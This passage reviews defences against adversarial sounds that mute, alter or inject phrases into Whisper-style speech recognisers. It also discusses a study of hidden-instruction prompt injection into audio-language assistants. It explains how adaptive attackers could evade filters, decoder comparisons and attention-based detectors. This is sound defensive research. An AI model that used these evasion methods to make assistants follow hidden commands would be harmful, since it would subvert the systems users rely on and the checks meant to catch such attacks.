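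False alarms are the main difficulty. Liu and colleagues, whose adversarial sounds imitate a phone notification or a car horn, acknowledge that a detector might flag genuine notifications and horns. A real notification tone recurs across thousands of recordings, as an attack would, so a detector can't tell them apart by repetition alone. The service would also need to check whether recordings that open with the sound have unusual transcripts, such as ones that all begin with the same sentence.

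Another proposal is to restrict special tokens. A program could forbid Whisper from producing end-of-text as its first token, which would block the original muting attack. But Whisper would then have to output some text even for a silent recording. Because the rule covers only the first token, it also wouldn't stop Wong and Shen's partial suppression, which lets Whisper output a few words first. Attacks that insert a phrase need only ordinary words, so restricting special tokens wouldn't affect them.

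Whisper's no-speech detector still registers speech in muted recordings, so a check that needs less computation would be to raise an alarm whenever the detector finds speech but the transcript is empty. An attacker who knew about the check could train the sound to fool the detector as well.

Liu and colleagues' most promising idea is to run a CTC decoder and an attention decoder (the kind Whisper uses) on the same audio and reject the transcript if they disagree. Prepended sounds have muted attention decoders and replaced their transcripts, but have almost never done either to a CTC model, so an attacker would struggle to make both decoders give the same false text with these attacks. But insertion works on both kinds of decoder, and an attacker might be able to train one sound to insert the same phrase into both transcripts.

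Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing with several different models, which multiplies the computation needed. Wong and Shen didn't design their transfer test to evaluate this defence, but it suggests that comparing transcripts might catch some attacks. A sound that muted Whisper's small model on 94.8% of recordings muted the tiny model on none, and a sound built for the tiny model muted the small one on none. The unaffected model's word error rate stayed close to normal, so a second copy of Whisper in a different size would have exposed both attacks. But Raina and colleagues trained one sound to mute more than one version of Whisper, so the models would have to differ more than those versions do, or stay secret.

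### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that did not account for the defence. If $d$ is the defence, say a filter, and $f$ is the recogniser, such an attacker looks for a sound that raises the loss of $f(x+\delta)$. An attacker who knows about the filter looks for one that raises the loss of $f(d(x+\delta))$, which may be a different sound. Wong and Shen's filter works by disturbing a sound that was optimised without any penalty for using frequencies near 7 kHz. An attacker who included the filter in the optimisation would probably put the energy at other frequencies.

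Liu and colleagues already trained their sounds to withstand similar changes. To prepare the sounds for real loudspeakers, they filtered them at random during training, with an upper cut-off between 4 and 8 kHz, and added up to two seconds of silence on each side, simulated echoes, and noise at 20 to 25 dB. A low-pass filter at 7 kHz or a small crop at the start is therefore much like the training conditions, and Liu and colleagues say such defences would have to fall outside that range to work. They leave tests against defences that adapt to their attack for future work.

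Choosing the defence at random for each recording doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can average over the random choices, just as they can average over different rooms. Chiquier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding randomness to the input is an ineffective defence. However, this averaging makes the attack louder, and so easier for people to notice. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, for example, had to be much louder to survive MP3 compression. Reporting how much louder an attack must be to beat a defence would therefore be more informative than reporting whether the defence stops it at one fixed volume.

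*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes sounds that make voice assistants follow hidden instructions. The researchers adapted defences from text-based assistants and tested them with audio made for the undefended model. Defences that acted on the prompt, the response or the output probabilities were ineffective, which is strong evidence against them because the audio wasn't designed to evade them. The sounds did shift the model's attention in a consistent way, which could help to detect them. A detector based on this shift would need a harder test than the failed defences, since an attacker could train a sound to keep the model's attention looking normal.

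Someone camouflaging a conversation has to choose the sound while speaking, but an eavesdropper can keep the recording and try new denoisers and recognisers on it for years. An eavesdropper with a copy of the camouflage network, or one trained the same way, could also add its sounds to thousands of recordings with known transcripts and train a recogniser on the result. Chiquier and colleagues trained their recogniser on PGD attacks, which resemble the camouflage less closely, so training on the camouflage itself might well bring the error rate below 52.5%.
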